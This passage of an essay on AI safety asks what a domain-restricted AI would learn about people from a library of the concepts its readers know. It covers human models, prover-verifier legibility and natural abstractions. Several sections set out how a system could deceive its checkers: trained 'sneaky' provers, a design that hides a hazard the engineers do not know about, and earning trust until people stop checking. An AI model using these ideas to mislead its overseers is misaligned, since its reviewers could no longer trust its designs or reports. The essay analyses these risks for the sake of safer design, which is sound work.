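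Some inferences of this kind have failed. Scholars once placed the homeland near the Baltic because several branches share a word for salmon, and salmon live in the rivers there. But the word may originally have meant a kind of trout found in other rivers. This method would not work on a library in one language, but it might work on one translated for readers of many languages.

### Piecing together scattered facts

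The researchers behind these findings all drew on more than a vocabulary, and a machine would need to as well. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether language models can infer a fact that no single training document states. In one experiment, a model trained on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code could state that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, without being shown examples or writing out its reasoning. Models trained on the results of individual coin flips could report whether a coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complex patterns.

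To name Paris, the model had to combine the distances with what it had already learned about where the other cities were and what people had written about Paris. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about people, so the experiments can't show what a domain-restricted system would infer from a library. They do show that a model may still learn a fact that was removed from its training data if enough related facts remain.

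### Twelve entries

In this invented example, a system knows physics and animal biology but nothing about people. It receives a general library that includes the twelve entries below. Each row gives one inference the system might draw.

| Entry | Definition | Inference about people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt | Sister of either parent | They have one concept for both parents' sisters | Follows |
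| Green | Colour of most leaves | They have a concept of it distinct from blue | Follows |
| Ten | Base of the number names | They have ten fingers | Likely |
| Ultrasound | Sound above 20,000 hertz | They can't hear it | Likely |
| Stair | Step about 18 cm high | They walk on legs much longer than that | Likely |
| Anaesthetic | Drug that prevents pain | They can feel pain | Likely |
| Widow | Woman whose husband has died | They form lasting pairs | Likely |
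| Alibi | Proof that an accused person was elsewhere | They sometimes accuse the wrong person | Likely |
| Vegetarian | Person who eats no meat | Most of them eat meat | Likely |
| Blue | Colour of a clear sky | All their languages have a word for it | Fails |
| Snow | Frozen water that falls as flakes | It snows where they live | Fails |
| Dragon | Large reptile that breathes fire | They have met one | Fails |

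Very little about people follows strictly from the library, because people can have a concept of something that doesn't exist. Logically, "widow" could be as fictional as "dragon", so the system has to use its other knowledge to tell them apart. Biology makes a fire-breathing reptile implausible, but animals that pair and die are ordinary. Related entries such as "funeral", "orphan" and "inheritance" would also support the inference that widows exist. They are weaker evidence than their number suggests, though, because fictional concepts such as "dragon", "wizard" and "elf" also form groups.

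"Ultrasound" is the clearest example of how physics helps a system learn about people from the library. The term refers to sound above about 20,000 hertz, but nothing special happens to sound in air at that frequency. A system with information about acoustics therefore has evidence that the boundary comes from the readers. Without that information, it couldn't tell that the number was unusual. The boundary does match the upper limit of human hearing, which is about 20,000 hertz.

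The system could also mistake the compiler's choices for facts about readers. *Categorical colour geometry* reports that English has thousands of colour names, but that a speaker ordinarily uses about 30 and only 11 count as basic. Libraries with 11 and 2,000 colour names could describe the same readers but would give very different impressions of how much those readers care about colour.

### A library of mathematics

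A purely mathematical library would contain only one of the twelve entries, "ten", and no information about pain, marriage or false accusations. But the estimate of 8,000 concepts for a mathematician included 2,000 common words, which would restore much of the information in the other eleven entries. To avoid this, the designer would have to remove nearly all the common words and have the system write in formal notation with a few connecting words.

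The system could still learn something about mathematicians from the remaining entries. If the library records the order in which people learn concepts, the system could see where that order differs from the order of the proofs, as it does for π, and infer that people follow a course of teaching. It could also infer from names such as "Galois group" that mathematicians name ideas after people, though it could work with codes instead of names. If it already knew every concept in the library, it would learn nothing from the definitions, only from which concepts its readers know.

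Mathematics can also explain entries that seem to be evidence about people. A full turn has 360 degrees, which is close to the number of days in a year, so a system that knew astronomy might infer that its readers' planet has a year of about that length. But 360 also has 24 divisors, more than any smaller number, which would make it a convenient choice on any planet. The system would therefore have less reason to infer the length of its readers' year, even though the inference would be right.

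An engineering library would reveal much more about people, because engineers design for human bodies. It would include the height of a handrail, the loudness that damages hearing and the voltage that can kill. Removing these entries would make the system worse at engineering.

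## Whether the library is the kind of human model that safety arguments warn against

A system doesn't necessarily become more dangerous by learning about its readers. Knowing that people have ten fingers, for example, would hardly help it deceive them. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives six reasons for concern about human models, which we can use to judge the library. Human models capture the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting what they want, such as approving whatever looks good in the time available. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish these procedures from what people would want after reflection.

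### Audits and short wrong answers

Their main example is an AI system that designs public transport for a new city. Its developers test it on invented cities, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments. If the system has no model of people, it cannot aim to impress its judges, so a design that looks good probably is good. If it has one, the design may look good partly because the system can model what its judges like. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying past tests instead of the material, which makes a high score weaker evidence of knowledge. They want audits to be independent, meaning the system's output should share as little information as possible with the judgement of the people who check it.

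A length test rewards answers for being short in the library *L*, which is different from rewarding them for being convincing. But shortness can still favour wrong answers. Take this claim:

> *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*.

The claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* uses only school concepts and fits on one line, and a reader who tries the first ten values will find ten primes. It holds from 0 to 39 but fails at 40, where the sum is 41 × 41. A correct statement has to limit *n*, which makes it longer, so a system that looked for the shortest answer would choose the false one.

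Suppose a system generates 1,000 candidate answers, of which 100 are right. If 20 per cent of the right answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones are short enough to pass the test, 20 right and 540 wrong answers remain, and the share of right answers falls from 10 per cent to less than 4. The test does not lower this share if wrong answers tend to be as long as right ones, which may be the case when a false theory needs many special assumptions to fit the facts.

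In mathematics, a proof checker can reject false statements before anyone measures their length, so the length test is only used to choose among correct answers. But engineers have no equivalent program to confirm that a bridge will survive real use.

A system can also learn to mislead people without any training on their reactions. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large language model to write solutions to school mathematics problems for a smaller model, the verifier, which estimated whether each solution was correct. They rewarded the large model for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. As training went on, people working under time limits became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The verifier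 had learned from known answers, not from people's judgements, but learning to fool it also made the large model better at fooling people.

This is a warning for any design that rewards a system for satisfying a stand-in for people. It applies less directly to a known-concept library, because the language models had already learned from human writing and the sneaky role rewarded deception. An argument's persuasiveness has no effect on a fixed list or a length limit. However, Kirchner and colleagues require a checkable system to have a verifier that rejects every wrong solution, and a length test alone accepts any wrong answer that is short enough.

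### What readers overlook

Manipulation is a more direct risk. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a system with a good psychological model could work out what mistakes people might make, which loopholes they might overlook and how they would respond to its behaviour. They think the design of a system that models people is very close to that of one that manipulates them, so a mistake in building the first might produce the second.

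The library does give a system some help of this kind. The system knows its subject, so it can subtract the library to get a list of everything in the subject that readers don't know. Suppose the readers are engineers who have never heard of hydrogen embrittlement, in which hydrogen absorbed during plating makes very strong steel crack under loads it should bear. The system could propose plated bolts of that steel and explain the proposal in sentences that are all true and use only familiar concepts, and none of the engineers would know to ask about hydrogen.

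A system without the library could leave out the same danger, but it would need luck to choose one that readers can't spot. In an invented example, a design can fail in 50 ways and readers know 45 of them. A system that hides one of the 50 at random has a 10 per cent chance of choosing one they don't know, while a system with the library can choose one every time. To exploit this, the system would also need a reason to seek approval and some idea of how people check designs. An honest system could use the same list to decide which dangers to explain, and a designer could require the system to report every possible failure it has identified and define those outside *L*.

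The library doesn't show when readers' attention will lapse. Every mathematician understands division by zero, but a tired one may still miss it in line 12 of a proof. A system would need a model of human error, not just a list of concepts, to identify line 12 as a good place to hide it.

### Values, threats and simulated minds

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a bug could make a system pursue the wrong goal without limit. They would rather that goal be something abstract, such as solving puzzles, than something close to human preferences, because the worst outcomes depend on information about people. In 2019 OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while training a language model on human ratings. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training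 had finished.

Reversing the sign of a length test would produce the longest, most obscure answers possible, which would be useless but not cruel. The library has entries such as "pain", but it doesn't rank outcomes as better or worse. It could make things worse only if some other fault gave the system a goal involving one of those entries.

The lack of a ranking also answers the concern about threats. If a system's goals depend on people's values, an outsider can threaten those values to make the system do what the outsider wants. A system whose goals concern only proofs and their length gives an outsider much less to threaten, and adding a list of what people understand doesn't change that.

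Their remaining two reasons concern models that closely resemble people. "Mind crime" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating beings that exist inside a computation, and a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be such a being. Predicting people who pursue goals might also lead a system to develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling adds only a little to this risk. A list of concepts raises neither concern, because it does not think or pursue goals. But a designer might replace the list with a simulated reader that works through each answer and reports whether it understood. This would probably measure intelligibility better, but it would bring both concerns back.

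Even an abstract task carries a little information about people, and a transport system would be hard to specify without some model of them, as Kumar and Garrabrant admit. So it makes sense to compare the library with what the task already reveals about people. A mathematician's library, roughly estimated at 2.4 million bits, would probably give a theorem prover far more information about people than any other source. A system that designs staircases, however, needs measurements of human bodies even without a library.

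### Concepts, approval, error and motive

Most of the danger in these arguments comes from knowing what people approve of, where they go wrong and what they want. The library records which concepts they have, and for an entry such as "prime" the separation is clear. It breaks down when the concept is itself about approval, error or motive:

| Entry | Definition | What a system could learn about people |
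|---|---|---|
| Prime | Whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide | They can follow statements about primes |
| Proof by authority | Accepting a claim because an expert made it | They sometimes approve of claims without checking |
| Gambler's fallacy | Belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely | They make this mistake about chance |
| Trust | Relying on someone without checking | They stop checking those who have proved reliable |
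| Bribe | Payment for a dishonest favour | Some of them will break rules for money |

"Trust" may be the most useful of these concepts to a deceptive system, which could infer that it should answer small questions correctly until people stop checking. A designer could delete all of these concepts except "prime" from a mathematical library with little loss. Concepts about people are harder to remove from an engineering library, because engineers need some of them, such as operator error and warning labels.

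Mathematicians also use phrases that can win a reader's approval without an argument. "Clearly" and "it is well known that" would be on any list of phrases they understand, and either can replace ten lines of proof. A length test would therefore reward a system for writing "clearly" wherever a proof is difficult. To prevent this, the designer could require every step to expand into a formal proof that a checker accepts.

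Even a library without such entries can help reveal motives if the system also observes behaviour. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only through a building that is unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the building will conclude that she prefers fast food.

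The usual method estimates *P*(*R* | *ζ*), the probability that a person has the goals *R* given the observed behaviour *ζ*. Rane and colleagues estimate *P*(*R*, *T̃* | *ζ*), where *T̃* is the person's possibly simplified picture of how the world responds to actions. They tested both methods on simulated walkers in small mazes. When a walker didn't know about the shortcuts and reached its preferred goal in only one of three mazes, the usual method gave a high probability to the wrong goal, while theirs identified the right one. They also showed the same routes to 100 people, whose judgements were much closer to the new method's results than to the usual method's.

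Rane and colleagues present this as a way to understand people better, but it also shows how a library could reveal what readers approve of. When readers reject an answer, a system without *L* can't tell whether they failed to understand it or disliked it. If the system has *L* and the answer was short and used only familiar concepts, dislike becomes the more likely explanation. Each rejection then carries more information about what readers approve of, so a designer who supplies the library has a stronger reason to withhold readers' reactions from the system.

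### Three places to keep the library

The designer can put the library in the objective that the system optimises, give it to a separate translator, or keep it away from machines. These choices differ in how strongly they push answers towards whatever passes human judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish optimisation inside the system from the "outer loop", in which people reject an output and rebuild the system that produced it. The outer loop also favours systems that happen to fool their judges, but Kumar and Garrabrant argue that it does so less strongly and less often.

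A rough calculation, not in their essay, shows the difference. Choosing the best of a million candidates applies about 20 bits of selection, and a system can do this for every answer. A person who accepts or rejects a finished system supplies at most one bit, so ten rounds of rebuilding supply at most ten bits over the whole project.

If the library is in the objective, the system can search for answers that its readers will understand, as with Ben's five-line proof. But this also creates strong pressure towards anything that looks short in *L*, and probably makes the system less accurate. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that Kirchner and colleagues' model solved about 60 per cent of problems when trained to be checkable as well as correct, compared with 80 per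 cent for a model trained only to be correct.

Kim and Lee tested a way to avoid the tax by separating the two jobs. They trained one language model, the solver, to get school mathematics problems right, and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote each finished solution to convince a small verifier and was penalised if it changed the final answer. On 1,024 test problems, the translated solutions were right 56.9 per cent of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0. A single model trained for both jobs was right 22.3 per cent of the time, though Kim and Lee note that it had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may also have lowered its score.

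The same arrangement would give *L* only to the translator, which would see only finished answers, so the library couldn't influence which answers the solver found. The experiment only partly supports this. The solver and translator both started from a language model trained on human text, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, though they observed that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured.

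A translator that keeps the solver's final answer may not keep the solver's reasoning. It could attach a neat but false argument to a correct number. It could also make the solver's mistakes more convincing. Kim and Lee discouraged this by penalising persuasive translations of wrong answers, which they could do because they knew the right answers. Nobody knows the right answer to an open problem. In mathematics, a designer could instead require each translation to convert back into a formal proof of the same theorem. A translator also can't help when the solver's answer has no short statement in *L*, even if a different answer would have had one.

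If no machine has the library, human experts have to study the raw output and write the explanations themselves. Selection then comes only from the outer loop, and the experts use their own concepts instead of the list. This is the safest choice by Kumar and Garrabrant's standards, but also the slowest. An expert working through ten formal steps a minute would need about 1,700 hours, or roughly a working year, for a proof of a million steps. Most such proofs would go unread, and the explanations people did write would contain mistakes.

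The translator looks like the best compromise for mathematics, because a checker can catch many of its errors. In engineering, it would have to explain designs to people, and no comparable check would catch its errors, so its readers would depend much more on its honesty.

### Shah's case for information about people

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, thinks that avoiding human models gives up too much usefulness. A system could do a vast number of things, and people want only a few of them, so Shah expects the most useful systems to be the ones that get the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly. By this argument, a library helps less than its size suggests, because its millions of bits describe how to state an answer and hardly any of them help a system choose which problem to solve.

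*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a conversation in which the two researchers tried to locate their disagreement. Shah argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task and much less on who trains it, so a physics system might learn little about people even from human trainers. Garrabrant replied that trainers give a system much more information about themselves when they oversee how it reasons as well as whether its results are right. Shah accepted this for physics and guessed that such oversight might multiply the information about people by ten, a number he said he had made up. For a sales system, he thought it would add about 1 per cent. A length test in *L* is partly feedback of this kind, because its result depends on how a system argues as well as what it concludes.

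Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had become that they are hard to inspect. He thought that with perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might be able to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people. He had no hope that they could tell whether a system thinking about people was trying to manipulate them or help them. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. If that is right, putting the library inside the solver would make the solver harder to monitor, however little the library reveals about people, because inspectors could no longer treat every sign that the solver is thinking about readers as a warning. They still could if only a translator had the library.

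Shah was more optimistic about oversight, though he agreed that it gets harder when a task comes close to manipulation. He also feared that keeping a system ignorant of people would stop working as it became more capable. A system far more intelligent than people might want more resources, quickly learn about the people in its way and act against them. A small library would offer little protection, since the system could find out the rest. Garrabrant didn't want to rely on ignorant systems forever either. He gave the approach a small but real chance of success and thought it deserved more work because he was pessimistic about the alternatives too. Shah thought human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

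A commenter on Bensinger's transcript proposes, as a compromise, a system with a deliberately narrow model of people. It might understand social life no better than a five-year-old does but have unlimited ability at physical tasks. A known-concept library is also a narrow model, since it covers what readers understand and leaves out most of how they behave.

### Sharing concepts before values

Some researchers want AI systems to learn people's concepts as early as possible. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue that people and machines have to share concepts before they can share values. A young child who sees juice poured from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one may think there is now more juice, so the child and an adult would struggle to agree on a fair split even if both wanted one. Machines' concepts can differ from ours more than children's do. One image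 classifier had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the animals. Rane and colleagues also say a self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian because it lacked the concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk.

Their argument is strongest for systems that act among people or on their behalf. A theorem prover doesn't need a human idea of fairness, so a designer who uses it only for mathematics can accept their reasoning and still withhold most human concepts. The snow example does matter for the library, because a list of names is useless if the system attaches them to the wrong things.

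Engineering is a harder case. Someone who asks for a safe bridge has an idea of safety that the system may lack, so the designer would have to specify loads and tolerances instead. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about. London's Millennium Bridge, designed by people, closed two days after it opened in June 2000 because pedestrians made it sway sideways. They adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse. A system with no information about how people walk could have met every written requirement and produced the same bridge.

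## How natural abstractions could shorten the library

Most of the estimated 12 million bits for word meanings describe things in the world, such as accordions and bridges, rather than the people who read about them. A system that has already formed the concept of a bridge doesn't need a description of one, so the designer can just point to the concept and mark it as one that readers also have. If machines form most human concepts without studying people, the library shrinks to a set of marks showing which of the system's concepts readers share.

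### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A natural abstraction is a concept that many different learners would form because of how the world is structured. Temperature is the usual example. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, but predicting how the air will affect something a metre away requires only a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, generalised this pattern into the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstraction*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, reproduces his claim that for most systems, a short summary contains nearly all the information that matters far away from the system, and that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. He also claims that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same concepts. In his slides, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he extends the hypothesis to "most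 human concepts" and adds that something like it must often be true for science to work as it does.

Some of the evidence comes from how babies learn words. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the things a word could mean before they hear it. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide a thousand objects into dogs and everything else, and a child who thought them all equally likely would have to ask about every object. A child who already had a million candidate concepts could find the right one with about 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. But babies have the same kind of brain as well as the same world, so their success doesn't show that a machine would arrive at the same candidates.

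*Natural Abstractions*, a long review by Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), gives formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results and criticises the programme's progress, methods and relevance to making AI safe. Wentworth largely accepted one of the criticisms, that several key claims lacked theoretical support. *Natural Latents*, published two years later, provides some of that support.

### When one learner's concept is a function of another's

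Wentworth and Lorell start from a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known. Two models can make exactly the same predictions and still be completely different inside. So even if a machine predicts the world just as we do, we can't assume it has our concepts.

Their theory concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who both observe two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. These might be two distant samples of the same gas. Each learner explains the observations with a latent, a quantity that the learner infers and doesn't observe directly. Call Alice's latent *A* and Bob's *B*. There are three conditions:

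- **Agreement.** Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂.
- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows the latent, *X*₁ carries no further information about *X*₂. In Bob's case, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *B*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *B*) × *P*(*X*₂ | *B*).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out the latent. In Alice's case, *A* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

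A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Temperature comes close when the gas is in equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in either sample, and once we know that reading, the exact positions of the molecules in one sample tell us almost nothing about those in the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice and Bob agree about the observations and Bob's latent mediates, then any natural latent of Alice's is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knew *B* could calculate *A*. Their proof uses diagrams, but when the conditions hold exactly, there is also a short argument in words. Fix any value of *B*. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are then independent, and so are *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂), since each depends on only one of them. But *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are always equal, because both are *A*. If two independent quantities are always equal, neither can vary.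 So *A* has just one value for each value of *B*.

In this argument, Alice's concept *A* needs to satisfy only redundancy, not mediation, for Bob's explanation to contain it. If *A* also satisfies mediation, it leaves out nothing the two parts have in common. If Bob's latent *B* is natural as well, the argument also works in the other direction, so *A* and *B* carry the same information.

The conditions are also the most general ones that give this guarantee, as long as Alice knows nothing about Bob except that he agrees with her predictions and that his latent mediates. Bob could use the whole of *X*₁ as his latent, which mediates because *X*₂ adds no information about *X*₁ once *X*₁ is known. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also use *X*₂, so her latent must be a function of *X*₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy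 condition. If Alice knew more about Bob, for instance that he has little memory, weaker conditions might be enough.

Real observations seldom satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors. Let *ε*_red be the most uncertainty about *A*, in bits, that remains after seeing one part, and let *ε*_med measure how far *X*₁ and *X*₂ are from independent given *B*. The uncertainty about *A* for someone who knows *B* is then at most

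*H*(*A* | *B*) ≤ *ε*_med + 2*ε*_red.

Small errors in the conditions therefore cause only small errors in the translation, which matters a great deal for any practical use.

Some pairs of observations have no informative natural latent. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are single flips of a coin of unknown bias, they sometimes differ, so no interesting quantity has the same value whichever flip it is computed from. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when some quantity is the same in both parts and the parts are otherwise independent. The learners also have to agree on how to divide the world into parts. A leaf or a piece of bark is usually enough to tell that it came from a tree, but a single atom is not.

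### Two thousand flips of a coin

Longer runs of flips do have something in common. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips.

Here *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the two batches, *B* is the coin's bias and *A* is the majority in the first batch. The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. The majority is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first unless the coin is close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias only to within about 0.03, so for roughly 6 per cent of coins the second batch leaves nearly a full bit of uncertainty about the first majority. Averaged over all coins, the uncertainty is 0.058 bits.

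With *ε*_med = 0 and *ε*_red = 0.058, the formula implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the reader to show that 0.058 is enough. A direct calculation, not in the paper, gives about 0.04. So if Bob thinks only in terms of biases and Alice only in terms of majorities, he can still translate nearly everything she says.

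He can't rely on the reverse. Coins that land heads 60 and 90 per cent of the time usually have the same majority, yet their batches look very different, so the majority doesn't mediate. The bias is a better candidate for a natural latent, and Wentworth and Lorell treat the bias of a die this way, with 500 rolls in each part. But a bias has endless decimal places, and no batch can determine them all. If we divide the range of possible biases into ten equal bands, one batch reduces the uncertainty about the coin's band from 3.3 bits to about 0.3. Even when the band is known, the batches share roughly one bit of information about where in the band the bias lies. Narrower bands reduce this shared information but are harder to identify from one batch. These figures are rough calculations from Carol's example.

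The bias fits better with a looser kind of natural latent, where either part gives the same information about the latent without determining its value. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in their LessWrong post *Natural Latents* that wherever a looser latent exists, a strict one exists too, at least approximately. They later added that the proof had a fatal flaw and that the problem is still open. The theorem about translation doesn't depend on the answer, but the number of everyday concepts it covers may.

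### Selection bits

Now suppose the hypothesis is true, and that any capable learner can form the same *N* concepts. People have only *n* of them. The designer no longer has to describe those *n* concepts, only to tell the system which ones they are. The information this takes is the selection bits:

log₂ (*N* choose *n*),

where "*N* choose *n*" is the number of ways to pick *n* things out of *N*. With five concepts and a reader who has two of them, there are ten possibilities, which takes 3.3 bits. For the 40,000 words and idioms in the 12-million-bit estimate, the result depends on *N*:

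| Concepts any learner could form (*N*) | Selection bits for 40,000 | Bits per concept |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 97,000 | 2.4 |
| 1 million | 242,000 | 6.1 |
| 10 million | 376,000 | 9.4 |
| 1 billion | 642,000 | 16.1 |

Every value of *N* in the table is an assumption, since nobody has counted the natural abstractions. The literature on them doesn't contain this calculation. The result isn't very sensitive to *N*. The selection takes about a fiftieth of the 12 million bits with a million concepts to choose from, and about a twentieth with a billion. The formula also treats every set of 40,000 concepts as equally likely. People learn some concepts before others, so a system that used the usual order would need fewer bits.

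A system that writes in words also has to store which word goes with which concept, and the earlier lower bound of 553,809 bits is for this mapping. Adding the selection from a million brings the total to about 796,000 bits. If the system writes in codes and a separate program turns them into words, the system needs only the selection.

Someone still has to establish which of the system's concepts is "bridge". Wentworth and Lorell argue that natural latents make translation possible in principle, but concede that the learners still have the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents. By the same arithmetic as for the child, 20 well-chosen labelled examples could pick out one concept from a million. That is far less than a full description, but 40,000 concepts would still need up to 800,000 labels.

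The saving changes the objection that the library is a model of people. The library no longer has to store information about the world, such as the shape of an accordion, which was about people only in that they have the concept. It still has to record which of the available concepts people have, and that information is entirely about people. So the human model in the library is perhaps fifty times smaller than the estimate for word meanings suggests, but it doesn't disappear unless people have every concept on the list.

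A smaller list can reveal as much about its readers as a larger one. A system that can form a million concepts has broad knowledge of the world, which helps it interpret the list, and it can also detect which concepts are missing. Many insects navigate by the pattern of polarised light in the sky. If the library included "rainbow" and "sunset" but no concept of that pattern, that would be some evidence that its readers can't see it.

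### Senses, surroundings and goals

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood argues that two minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", however long it looks at the same scene as a system with a colour camera. Someone who has never come across a laptop won't have a concept of one. A tarantula exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history won't form a concept of Bulgaria, because its brain is too small.

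Harwood's most careful example is about goals. Two programs play a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares, whose colours they can change. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, and the other for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. Neither has enough memory to store a separate instruction for every square. Harwood expects the first to develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the second to develop "edge" and "middle", though they see the same grid and have the same limits. He hasn't run the experiment, but the prediction is plausible. He says that if we restrict the hypothesis to minds with the same senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

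Wentworth, replying to Harwood, agrees that the minds need mostly the same environment to converge. He doesn't think they need the same senses, although the more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be before they converge. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but they developed concepts of both as their abilities grew. He also doesn't think the minds need similar goals. He would count it against the hypothesis if systems with different goals failed to converge, provided their goals required general abilities and they had acquired them. He thinks the world has a discrete set of natural concepts, not a continuous range, and that a mind could do without them only with vastly more computation or data. Weaker and narrower minds use only some of these concepts, and they are more likely to use the same ones if they have similar senses and goals.

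Harwood's programs are about as narrow as a mind can be, so they are weak evidence against this version. But the reply makes the hypothesis harder to test, because its defenders can explain any missing concept by saying that the mind wasn't general enough. The reply also depends on how capable minds would behave, which the theorem doesn't settle. Wentworth and Lorell argue that minds with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, since these are the smallest summaries that keep everything the parts share, but they offer this as an intuition, not a proof. The theorem allows Bob to use the whole of *X*₁ as his latent. He could then calculate Alice's concept from it, but he wouldn't have formed that concept separately, so a designer couldn't point to it in his mind.

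The two sides disagree less about the size of the library than they seem to. Both accept that senses, surroundings and goals influence which concepts a limited mind, such as a person's, uses. The selection bits therefore largely record what people can perceive, where they live and what they want.

### Could a simple rule make the selection?

If those influences are regular enough, a short rule might replace most of the list. The designer could tell the system to assume that readers have the most common concepts, up to some cutoff. If the system ranked a million concepts by itself, stating the cutoff would take only about 20 bits.

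A rule for predicting which concepts readers know might select whatever is useful to a land animal that weighs about 70 kilograms and handles objects between a millimetre and a few metres across. That would favour trees, stairs and rain over molecules and galaxies, though it wouldn't explain why readers know about dragons or the offside rule. How common something is in the world would be a poor guide, because bacteria far outnumber spoons, yet people had spoons for thousands of years before anyone had the concept of a bacterium.

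No one seems to have tested how well a rule of this kind predicts what people know, but we can calculate how many bits it would take to correct its mistakes. Suppose the rule chose 40,000 concepts out of a million and half of them were right. The designer would have to mark 20,000 wrong choices and add 20,000 missing ones, which takes about 180,000 bits, compared with 242,000 to specify the whole list without the rule. If 90 per cent were right, the corrections would take about 56,000 bits. Even a very good rule would therefore leave a list of exceptions much longer than the rule itself, and many of the exceptions would probably come from history and custom.

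A rule that predicts which concepts readers have is a model of people, even if it takes only 30 bits. One such rule starts from a fact about bodies, that readers weigh about 70 kilograms, and adds a theory of what people know, that readers have the concepts that would be useful to such a body. A system that applies this rule ends up with most of the library. A short rule therefore reduces how much the designer has to tell the system, but not how much the system learns about people. An accurate short rule would also weaken the case for keeping the library secret, because a capable system might guess the rule without help.

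In mathematics, a system could rank concepts without any information about bodies, by how much they shorten its own proofs. If mathematicians chose their concepts because they shorten proofs, its ranking would resemble theirs. But the measurements of MathLib didn't show which definitions account for most of the compression, so nobody yet has such a ranking to compare with what mathematicians know.

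### Concepts the system has no reason to form

All these savings assume that the system has formed the concepts. The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree about the same observations, but designers of a domain-restricted AI deliberately keep it from observing most of human life. A theorem prover has never observed a tree, so a designer can't point to its concept of one. The theory offers no direct guarantee for mathematical concepts either, because it deals with probabilities, and it isn't obvious what the two observed parts would be when the facts are fixed, as they are in arithmetic. None of Wentworth and Lorell's worked examples comes from pure mathematics.

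The earlier estimate for a mathematician was 6,000 technical concepts and 2,000 common words. If the system has already formed all the technical concepts, and they make up one in 25 of the concepts it has available, marking them takes about 36,000 bits, compared with 1.8 million to describe them. The 2,000 common words still take 600,000 bits, because the system has to learn them from descriptions. The library is then about a quarter of its former size, and nearly all of it describes common words.

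Other concepts may be missing because they aren't natural. The English concept "teenager" covers ages 13 to 19 because those numbers end in "teen". A machine that studied human growth might form a concept of adolescence, but it would have no reason to start it at exactly 13. The theorem doesn't guarantee that people's concepts are natural latents, so the designer would have to find the exceptions and describe them. If 4,000 of the 40,000 concepts had to be described at 300 bits each, the descriptions would take 1.2 million bits, about five times as much as the original selection from a million. The library would then take about 1.4 million bits, mostly for descriptions of unnatural concepts, which is still far below 12 million.

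Brill makes a similar point about goals. An agent with unusual final goals needs extra concepts to describe them, beyond the natural ones it uses to get things done. Natural selection shaped people's most basic goals, so natural concepts may be enough for those, but Brill doubts that this extends to cultural values. Hardly anyone who isn't a religious Jew would come up with the concept of a kosher animal independently. Brill expects an AI to form such concepts anyway if it has enough reason to predict people's behaviour. The same goes for marriage, bribery and the law, which are regular features of the world for any machine that watches people. If its designers keep a system from watching people, it would have to get these concepts from the library, and their descriptions are entirely about people.

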